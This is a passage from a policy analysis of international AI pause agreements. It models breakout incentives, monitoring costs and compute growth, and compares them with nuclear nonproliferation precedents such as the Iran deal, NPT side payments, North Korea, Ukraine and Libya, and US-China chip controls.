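A government worried about its rival may still want much more monitoring. The rival might value victory more than expected or misjudge its chances, and an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take ln(10) / 12, or 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even the most monitoring they would pay for leaves a breakout with about a 51% chance of success. The agreement therefore depends heavily on each government correctly judging how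 tempted its rival is to break out.

### How growing compute shortens the window

The follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag because it relies largely on diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has progressively less to copy and must close the last part of the gap mainly through its own research.

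The pause stops capability research, but companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The growth rate is plausible, since the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same doubling time for the compute used in frontier training over the past decade, but the total stock of chips may not grow as fast as the largest training runs.

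A secret programme that starts later in the pause has the same gap to close but more compute with which to close it:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

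The two bounds meet when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, and catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. After this, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring required would leave both countries worse off than racing. By month 24, the agreement is worth 0.70 to each of them, compared with 1.0 from racing.

A comparison of the two countries' best models would show no change, because the follower is still six months behind. A fixed inspection standard would also become unsafe over time. Detecting a secret programme within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a programme started at month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months, before inspectors found it.

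### What moves the date

Gan varies the example in several ways, each time asking for the last month in which both countries would still accept adequate monitoring.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
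| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | None |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | None |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. Gan simulates a 36-month pause in which the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and finds that this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the example raises the value of refraining from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out is then less tempting, each country will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is long enough. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement still gains time if this adds less than about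 27% to the cost of monitoring.

If monitoring cost half as much, the example would end at month 31.8, though cooperation could continue. Only 4.2 months of the pause would then remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it.

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could keep staff and plans ready to resume at once, but the preparations for responding to a breakout would also leave a country ready to start one. A rival may find it hard to tell which purpose they serve.

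Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to a secret programme. A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement with this follower could begin if monitoring cost half as much. If both countries have the same capability, a secret programme puts one of them ahead immediately. No amount of monitoring would deter it if any lead were decisive, so an agreement between equals depends on how large a lead has to be before it matters.

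### Whether a five-year pause could last

The pause in Plan A lasts 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, and no date in the table is close to that. Gan's equations imply that the agreement would fail after about three years, even if monitoring cost half as much and the pause were long enough for the example to continue.

But Plan A's compute would grow more slowly during those years. According to its supplement, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the stock of compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, doubling every one to three years. The next table applies those rates to Gan's equations, with the same 12-month initial window, payoffs and monitoring cost.

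| Rivals | Compute doubles every six months | Every year | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and a follower six months behind | 19 months | About 34 months | About 95 months |
| Equals, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12 months | 22 months | 60 months |

The second row is closer to Plan A, which would publish frontier research so that other countries could catch up. On these figures, a five-year pause between equals lasts all five years only at the slowest growth rate.

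Even this may be too optimistic, because Gan's pause begins once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts. Gan assumes research at that level is ten times as fast with the same compute, so a secret programme might gain a decisive lead in much less than a year.

Forethought raises a similar concern through a different argument. In Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes a weaker effect, with ten times the compute making research only about three times as fast.

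Both calculations assume the cheat can use the chips that accumulate during the pause, but a programme running on hidden chips could not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident, and think perhaps a million of today's 20.2 million chips, about 5%, would remain unaccounted for.

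A comment on behalf of the Plan A team, under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, gives a roughly 10% chance that a hidden project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock does not grow and a hidden project gains little from waiting. The shrinking window matters mainly when a country secretly misuses its declared data centres or openly takes them out of the agreement, so late in a pause inspectors should worry more about declared chips than about the few that are hidden.

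### How much depends on the assumptions

Small changes to the invented payoffs can rule out any agreement. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require 0.058 findings a month from the start, slightly more than either country would pay for.

An agreement can fail because racing is too dangerous or because it is too safe. In the main example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in the simulation behind Gan's model the risk is 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by joining the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. At a 28% risk, the threat is credible at once, but the countries gain so little from refraining that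 the agreement fails after about three days.

Gan also assumes that the halted leader loses decisively if the follower overtakes it. In the same simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would fall behind but, after restarting, would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The follower gains a lasting advantage only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

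The leader's opportunity to cheat gets less attention. Gan fixes the follower's response time at 12 months throughout the pause, although the leader's compute grows too. If that response time shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement fails at month 12.4. The follower may therefore be the first to find the agreement unsafe.

In the model, every finding is true, public and convincing, but real findings may be none of these. According to Baker, the IAEA seems to identify suspected undeclared sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which other governments can dismiss as disinformation. If governments disbelieved half of all findings, each useful finding would cost twice as much, which is enough to rule out the agreement. If they believed a false finding, the race could restart for no reason.

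Gan counts the resources that inspection uses but not the security loss that Coe and Vaynman emphasise. At the start of the pause, the countries could accept a total loss of 47 for each unit of monitoring. Inspection uses 27 of this, so a security loss above 20 would prevent an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) argues that near-term research and policy can reduce both the resources used and the security loss. By Gan's figures, this work could determine whether an agreement is possible.

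Finally, adequate monitoring does not guarantee restraint. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which both countries still do best by cheating if each expects the other to cheat, regardless of the number of inspectors.

### How nuclear negotiators held breakout time steady

"Breakout time" is the time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. According to JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group, it depends on how much enriched uranium the country has, how enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of the country's centrifuges. The group warned that a breakout time under two months might leave the United States and its partners unable to detect an Iranian attempt and respond effectively.

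Before the 2015 deal with Iran, estimates of its breakout time ranged from weeks to about three months. American negotiators had instructions to extend this to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Besides capping the level of enrichment, the deal limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type. The negotiators could loosen one limit if they tightened another, since a country with more uranium but fewer centrifuges can have the same breakout time.

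Limiting only the uranium stockpile would not have been enough. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that increasing enrichment capacity about 13-fold would cut breakout time from 12 months to four weeks, even with the stockpile still at 300 kg. For this reason, the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* argued that the final deal should specify Iran's total enrichment capacity. A fixed stockpile with growing enrichment capacity closely resembles Gan's pause, in which the capability gap stays the same while the means of closing it grow.

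The deal's restraint on breakout time would still weaken, though more slowly. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* projected that limits on advanced centrifuges would keep capacity steady in years 11 to 13. After seeing Iran's unpublished plans, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) instead estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. Breakout time fell sooner than either had projected. After the United States left the deal and Iran exceeded its limits, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) put it at 3.8 months.

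The AI equivalent of limiting centrifuges is to limit the total number of chips as well as what people do with them. If compute stopped growing in Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on building more compute while software advances slowly. Governments could relax the ban later if it proved unnecessary, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already allowed.

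In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo proposes letting compute grow but having the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Any new race would then start with roughly the compute the parties had when they signed. This keeps the benefits of growth but depends on governments carrying out an extremely expensive threat.

Forethought concedes that limiting chips has its own dangers. Improving AI with more compute may be safer than improving it with new methods, partly because large models can do more of their reasoning in readable text. New methods would also reach secret projects more easily than chips would. Like a compute cap, a limit on chips would restrict AI capabilities less as methods improved.

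## Paying parties to refrain

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rivals are cheating, but they cannot make it want to join an agreement. Since the 1950s, governments have offered side payments (reactors, fuel oil, money and military protection) to states that might otherwise have built a bomb, although Barrett lists mutual-restraint goods as needing no financing.

### Restraint as something to buy

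Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the whole nuclear regime as a contract in which the founders, at first the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, obtain restraint from all other states. The founders can compensate those states, promise not to sanction them, or do both.

Suppose a bomb would give a state an advantage worth z over its neighbour and cost c to build. The founders offer a payment a for joining and threaten a sanction d for staying out. The state joins if:

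a ≥ z − c − d

With z = 10, c = 4 and d = 2, the payment has to be at least 4. If the founders raise the threatened sanction to 5, a payment of 1 is enough.

A state that joins may still cheat. If cheating goes undetected with probability q, the penalty needed to deter it is at least (z − c) / (1 − q) − a. With a payment of 4 and an even chance of detection, the penalty has to be 8. If inspectors catch only one cheat in five, it has to be 26. Threatening outsiders lets the founders offer a smaller payment, but part of the saving is lost because a member that receives less also has less to lose if inspectors catch it. Cutting the payment from 4 to 1 raises the necessary penalty from 8 to 11.

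The founders must also decide whether to offer everyone the same terms. A single treaty is cheaper to negotiate than separate deals, but it overpays states that would have joined for less. Suppose ten states would join for payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each separate deal costs 3 to negotiate. To bring in all ten on the same terms, the founders would have to pay each state 10, for a total of 100 before negotiation costs. Separate deals would cost 85, with 55 going to payments and 30 to negotiation.

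| Approach | States that join | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty that pays all of them 10 | 10 | 103 |
| Ten separate deals | 10 | 85 |
| One treaty that pays four states 4 each, and six separate deals | 10 | 82 |
| The same treaty, three separate deals, and three states left out | 7 | 46 |

If the founders value any one state's restraint at 10, the last approach is best, because each of the three most expensive states would cost more than that. Verdier finds the same three groups in the nuclear record. Mexico and Senegal quickly joined on the treaty's standard terms, South Korea and Taiwan needed separate promises and threats, and India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out.

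The theory assumes that the founders know each state's price and act as a single buyer, and both assumptions matter for AI. A real government, however, can exaggerate its price. The United States and China might jointly buy restraint from other countries, but in dealing with each other, each would be both buyer and seller.

### Peaceful technology for everyone

The first general offer came before the NPT, in December 1953, when Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace. Under this plan, the nuclear powers would share peaceful technology and an international agency would supervise it. The United States trained foreign scientists, supplied fuel, and from 1955 offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. Article IV of the NPT later made this kind of help part of the bargain. Article V also promised members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging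 canals, without charging them for the research, though nobody ever took up the offer.

Atoms for Peace was a flawed way to secure restraint because countries could take the technology and still build a bomb. India received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States after promising to use them peacefully. It used the reactor to make plutonium for a nuclear device, which it exploded in 1974 and called peaceful. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. In 1992, the main suppliers finally agreed to sell nuclear equipment only to states that put all their nuclear material under safeguards, but they exempted India in 2008.

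Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear assistance has spread the ability to build weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb. These programmes give a country skills, but also attract outside scrutiny and make it depend on foreign fuel that suppliers can cut off.

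The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted energy programmes. Some countries may also have sought help because they already wanted a bomb, which would exaggerate the effect Fuhrmann found. Together, the findings suggest that the safest incentive is one that must be renewed, such as reactor fuel, rather than one the recipient keeps, such as scientific training.

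### Protection for allies

Military protection has probably done more than technology to encourage restraint. Verdier tested which factors affected how soon 157 countries ratified the NPT. In any given year, a country with a formal defence guarantee from Washington or Moscow was 71% more likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A country that received an unusually large amount of American aid was only about 4% more likely to ratify, and one in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41% less likely.

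These figures measure how soon states signed, and a state can sign early because it never wanted a bomb. The result for aid also reverses when the analysis controls for whether a country is a democracy. Guarantees under the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas, were associated with slower ratification, which Verdier cannot explain. But individual cases support the main finding. Sweden, which was outside NATO, kept a weapons programme until 1972, whereas Norway ruled one out once it had NATO's protection.

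A guarantee can also serve as a threat. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the plan.

Before the superpowers could offer other states incentives to forgo nuclear weapons, they had to settle a dispute of their own. The United States wanted a fleet of nuclear-armed ships under NATO, and the Soviet Union feared this would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 they reached an understanding that kept existing arrangements in Europe but denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. The United States gave up the planned fleet, which was a small concession. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, credits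 this often overlooked bargain with opening the way to the NPT.

### North Korea, Ukraine and Libya

The clearest payments went to three states that the standard terms had not restrained. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. According to *The Price of Peace* (Cortright, 1997), American leaders feared that South Korea and Japan would feel pressure to build their own bombs if North Korea succeeded.

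Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. South Korea agreed to pay about 70% of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion. The United States spent about $400 million over eight years, mostly on oil.

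The freeze at Yongbyon held throughout. American negotiators had estimated that the site could make enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year once two larger reactors were finished, and North Korea never finished them. But it also began secretly working to enrich uranium. The United States confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, the consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The consortium had spent about $1.5 billion on reactors that never produced electricity. The deal secured a valuable delay at one site for far less than a war would have cost, but it did not get North Korea to give up pursuing nuclear weapons.

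Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads, though Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for fuel for Ukrainian power stations. In the first stage, lasting ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply 100 tonnes of fuel. The United States promised about $700 million for dismantling and economic aid. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

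Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to attack it, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have done better, because it might not have been able to keep a working arsenal and would have lost Western help by trying. Both sides completed the part of the deal in which each could stop if the other did, but Russia broke the promises it was trusted to keep after the warheads were gone.

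Libya had secretly bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design but had not enriched any uranium. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and American aircraft began removing the equipment within weeks. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government said disarming had left Libya open to attack.

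NATO intervened in Libya because of the uprising, and the disarmament deal had included no formal security guarantee. Libya was also still years away from a nuclear bomb in 2003. But another ruler considering a similar offer may care less about why NATO attacked than about the fact that three of the governments involved had earlier welcomed Libya's disarmament.

These cases show that Barrett's claim that states need not be paid to refrain holds for most states but not for the ones that matter most. Senegal did not need a special payment, while North Korea, Ukraine and Libya all received one.

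### When to pay, and for how long

A recipient paid in advance can keep its weapons, and a payer can withhold the money once the recipient has disarmed. Dividing the exchange into stages limits what either can lose. If a payment worth 100 is made in 20 equal parts, neither side risks more than 5 at a time. Staging suited Ukraine's warheads, which could be shipped by the trainload, but it does not help with something that changes hands all at once, such as a copy of an AI model.

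Payments also differ in whether the payer can take them back:

| Payment | When it came | Could the payer stop or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactors and training | Often before any promise to forgo weapons | Fuel yes, knowledge no |
| American protection of South Korea | Continuously | Yes |
| Fuel oil for North Korea | During the freeze | Yes |
| Power reactors for North Korea | Due in stages, never completed | Yes, until delivery |
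| Fuel for Ukraine | Alongside the warheads | Yes, at each stage |
| Sanctions relief for Libya | After disarmament | Yes |

A payment that can stop gives the recipient a continuing reason to comply, but also makes the recipient depend on the payer's goodwill. The Agreed Framework was not a treaty, and many Republicans opposed it. Their party won control of Congress 18 days after American diplomats signed the agreement. Oil deliveries were often late, and work on the reactors fell years behind schedule.

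If payments might stop, how much a state needs to be paid to refrain depends on whether it can reverse its decision. Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to a state that discounts the future by 10% a year. A permanent payment of 10 a year is then just enough to make it refrain. Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a new government stops paying. A state that can restart its programme when this happens still needs only 10, because it has merely postponed the bomb. A state that has destroyed everything and cannot restart needs about 20. Ukraine and Libya were in this position. Members of an AI pause who keep their chips would be able to restart, so they could accept a less reliable promise. But the same chips would let them break the agreement quickly.

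Paying a state that threatens to leave a treaty may encourage others to make the same threat. North Korea got far more than members that complied quietly. Few states have copied it, probably because a nuclear programme brings years of isolation before it brings any offer. The temptation to make such threats would be stronger in AI. A company or government can easily announce plans for a huge training run, and early work on it may be profitable even if nobody pays them to stop. A payer could reduce the problem by paying only for capacity that inspectors have confirmed, such as working data centres, and offering the same terms to everyone with similar capacity.

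### What AI leaders could offer

Cullen O'Keefe modelled his *Chips for Peace* proposal (2024) on Eisenhower's programme. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping chips and other essential inputs from states that stay out. This is almost exactly Verdier's contract, with a reward for members and a sanction for outsiders. The proposal best suits countries far from the frontier, which give up little by joining and could gain a lot.

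Hatz notes that such clubs risk dividing the world into countries that have the technology and countries that receive it, a complaint that countries without nuclear weapons have made for decades. The NPT+ proposal by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager (2024) partly addresses this by adding rules on how the countries with advanced AI may use it. Those countries would then offer restraint of their own as part of the bargain. The value of that promise depends on whether anyone can hold them to it, and Article VI of the NPT is a discouraging precedent.

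*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out three kinds of benefit that could be shared: resources such as chips, access to AI systems, and money earned from those systems. They differ in how much they would add to the capability that an agreement is trying to limit.

| Offer | Does it help the recipient build frontier AI? | Can the giver stop it later? |
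|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Yes, directly | No, apart from repairs and future supplies |
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Use of a model that the giver runs | Somewhat, through distillation | Yes, at once |
| A share of profits | Only if the recipient spends it on AI | Future payments only |
| Medicines and other products made with AI | Hardly | Future supplies only |

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, a gift of 10,000 chips would let the recipient break the agreement in about three days. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that access to advanced AI could reward states for joining a safety regime, but warns that the technology's dangerous uses may limit what anyone can share. Many of the countries that could benefit most also lack the electricity, internet connections and trained people to use it, so the offer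 may be worth less to them than it costs.

They mention the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent. The bank, in Kazakhstan, holds enough low-enriched uranium to fuel a large power reactor once. A country that loses its normal supplier can buy from it, so it has less reason to build an enrichment plant. Letting countries use a model over the internet follows the same principle, since they get the product without the means of making it. The comparison is imperfect because a recipient could train its own model on the outputs of the one it was given, a technique called distillation that has no equivalent for reactor fuel. The provider would therefore have to limit or monitor how much each recipient used the model.

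Paying in money avoids this problem because it transfers no dangerous technology, and it suits companies too. If the three racing laboratories in Gan's model agreed to pool half the prize and divide it equally, one of them would need a 4.5% cut in hazard, rather than 8.3%, to justify delaying alone for a month. Each laboratory would still want to win the other half, and all three would have to trust the accounts.

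### What China might accept

China is the hardest case because it is close enough to the frontier to have a lot to give up. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that slows both countries. In Verdier's terms, Washington would pay mainly by not imposing a sanction. Its most obvious lever is trade in advanced chips and the machines that make them.

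Second place might be so hard to accept because, as Goldstein and Salib wrote in earlier work, the winner of an AI race could gain unassailable military dominance and the loser could face annihilation if a war followed. Boudreaux and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, according to Hatz: rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The earlier example of two racing governments shows how threats and payments could substitute for each other. In that example, victory was worth 100, defeat 10 and catastrophe 0. Suppose China thinks a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and values a safe but permanent second place at 25.

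| China's estimate of its chance of winning | Value of racing | Payment needed to accept second place |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 19 |
| 35% | 33 | 8 |
| 20% | 22 | None |

A credible threat to restrict its supply of chips would move China down the table. This is the best argument for keeping export controls until there is an agreement, since a government that lifts them earlier has to pay more later. But the estimate in the first column is China's own, so the threat has little effect if Beijing expects its chipmakers to catch up or smugglers to fill the gap.

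Some evidence suggests that China wants the chip controls lifted. At an official dialogue on AI between the two governments in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Chinese AI companies have called the controls their biggest constraint. Many have rented Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. An American rule announced in November requires licences for such centres in Malaysia and four other countries (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

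Yet Washington got little in return when it relaxed the controls. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) made this complaint about the decision to sell China better chips, and added that China did not want them. In January 2026, the United States lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 to China, subject to a 25% tax. Months later, the commerce secretary testified that no sales were final and that China's own policy was an obstacle, according to The Washington Times.

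Chinese companies want computing power now, while their government wants to stop depending on a supplier that can cut China off. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes an earlier decision, to let Nvidia sell its weaker H20 chip, as a sharp break with the Biden administration's policy. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the next administration might reverse the policy again. Because Washington can stop supplying chips, they are a good form of payment for Washington but a poor one for Beijing.

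Another difficulty is that China can retaliate against trade threats. It has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that a trade threat may be enough to make everyone cooperate if its target cannot retaliate. If the target can retaliate, the threat can at best make universal participation a stable outcome, and nobody joining is then stable too.

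In a laboratory experiment, groups tried to link trade to a public good more often when a single player could impose the link, but they succeeded less often. Groups did better overall when the link took effect only after enough players had voted for it. The experiment involved many equal players, so it is indirect evidence about two great powers. It suggests that the United States should first agree on terms with the countries whose firms make the chips and chipmaking machines, because a threat from Washington alone risks a trade war and lets China turn to other suppliers.

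Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to keep safety talks separate from economic competition, partly because a Chinese state media account has warned that the talks could become another way to contain China. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, say much the same about American calls to slow down. A threat to restrict China's chip supply would seem to confirm this suspicion. That is a good reason to keep trade out of talks on avoiding accidents, where both sides gain from sharing information. It is less persuasive for a pacing deal, because much of the negotiation would be about how computing power is distributed.

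The most serious problem is that what China would most value in return for a pause is access to restricted chips, which provide the capability the agreement is meant to limit. In Gan's example, no agreement works if the follower has as much compute as the leader, so lifting chip controls in return for a pause could make the pause impossible to enforce. Supplying the chips only to jointly monitored data centres would reduce this danger but would not give China the independence it wants.

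Sebastian Mallaby has proposed a less ambitious exchange, summarised in Newser's *Op-Ed*. The United States would drop its chip controls on China, and the two countries would work together to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states. Neither would have to slow down, so China's extra compute would not undermine the agreement, but the deal would do nothing about the race between them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, came closer to addressing the race by proposing that both countries back the world's best laboratory, so that neither would come second. Each would own part of the result, but the Americans would be giving up a lead and would probably want to be paid for it.

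To make any offer, Washington must also decide what its controls are for. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes two options, trading the controls away in deals with China or enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. Half-enforced controls are a weak threat. If the United States has already relaxed them in return for soybean purchases or a successful summit, it cannot offer the same concession again for restraint in AI.

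## Responding to breaches, withdrawal and non-members

Payments and inspections will not keep every party in compliance, so the others need a plan for when one cheats or leaves. They have to confirm what happened, decide how serious it is, choose a response and carry it out while it can still make a difference.

### From an alarm to a response

Confirmation matters because an alarm may well be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is cheating, and that inspectors detect 90% of real breaches but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years in which the rival is honest. When they raise an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 32%. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise this to 81% if it agreed with the first, but it would leave less time to respond.

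Governments have usually responded slowly to nuclear breaches. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after its plant at Natanz became public knowledge.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets much shorter deadlines. It gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The accuser can then ask the agreement's executive council for a challenge inspection. If the council approves, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Even if the council approved at once, the process could take six days. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 50 times the cap. Requiring the owner to switch off disputed chips until the parties settle the complaint would remove much of this problem.

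The council's voting rule is a bigger weakness. Its first members would be the United States and China, and a challenge inspection would need consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this veto power by letting both countries run their own verification and see everything the technical body learns.

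The response to a confirmed breach should depend on the circumstances. When South Korea disclosed its laser enrichment experiments in 2004, the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. The quantities were tiny, and South Korea had come forward and was cooperating. The MIRI draft also allows a range of responses. The council could order extra monitoring, make a country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, including force.

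Governments can save time by settling some of these choices beforehand. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests agreeing on warning signs that would oblige both countries to slow or pause specified work. Her examples include an unusual jump in chip use and a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Both countries would still have to agree that a sign had appeared, but they would not have to negotiate the response during a crisis.

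### Threats that governments want to carry out

The threat of punishment deters a country from a breach only if that country expects the others to find punishment worthwhile once the breach has happened. They may lose trade or an ally's help by punishing the country. In Gan's model, for instance, a country responds to a breakout only if restarting its own programme still leaves it better off.

Pakistan escaped American sanctions for most of the 1980s because enforcing them would have interfered with another American goal. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for sending arms to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it waived the sanctions and offered $3.2 billion in aid. It did not cut off aid again until 1990, after Soviet troops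 had left, and by then Pakistan was able to build a bomb.

A government can make its threats more believable by writing them into law or by acting on them early. Verdier includes the cost of doing this in his model of the nuclear regime, and notes that states often establish a reputation by first imposing sanctions that are expensive for themselves. The parties to an AI agreement would start with no such reputation, so the first small breach might matter a great deal. If they ignored it, they would find it harder to convince anyone that they would respond to a large one.

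### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Sanctions rarely stop a nuclear weapons programme already under way, but Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of them deters states from starting one. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that made sanctions against states seeking the bomb much more likely. Governments that depended on American trade or protection could see what they would lose, and most did not start. The states that went ahead were mainly isolated ones with little to lose. Sanctions therefore fell on the governments least likely to give in, which gave them a misleadingly poor reputation.

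Suppose 20 states are considering building nuclear weapons. Fourteen depend on the United States and drop the idea because they fear sanctions, while the other six go ahead. The United States imposes sanctions on all six, and one of them stops. An observer who counts only the sanctions imposed sees one success in six, although the policy stopped 15 of the 20 states.

Miller supports the argument with statistics showing that, after the change in American policy, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. It is hard to be sure the threat of sanctions was the reason, because NPT membership grew and suppliers tightened their rules in the same period. Still, the finding is a good reason not to judge sanctions by North Korea and Iran alone.

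For AI, Miller's argument supports using sanctions to keep mid-sized countries from starting frontier programmes, particularly if they rely on imported chips. It suggests sanctions are much less likely to restrain the United States or China, since neither depends on another country the way South Korea depended on the United States.

### Pressure on allies

South Korea began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. American threats and promises persuaded it to give up a French plutonium plant in 1976. The following year President Jimmy Carter announced he would withdraw the remaining ground troops, which revived South Korean interest in a bomb. He later suspended the plan. The United States had leverage over South Korea because it protected the country, but doubts about that protection had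 helped prompt the weapons work.

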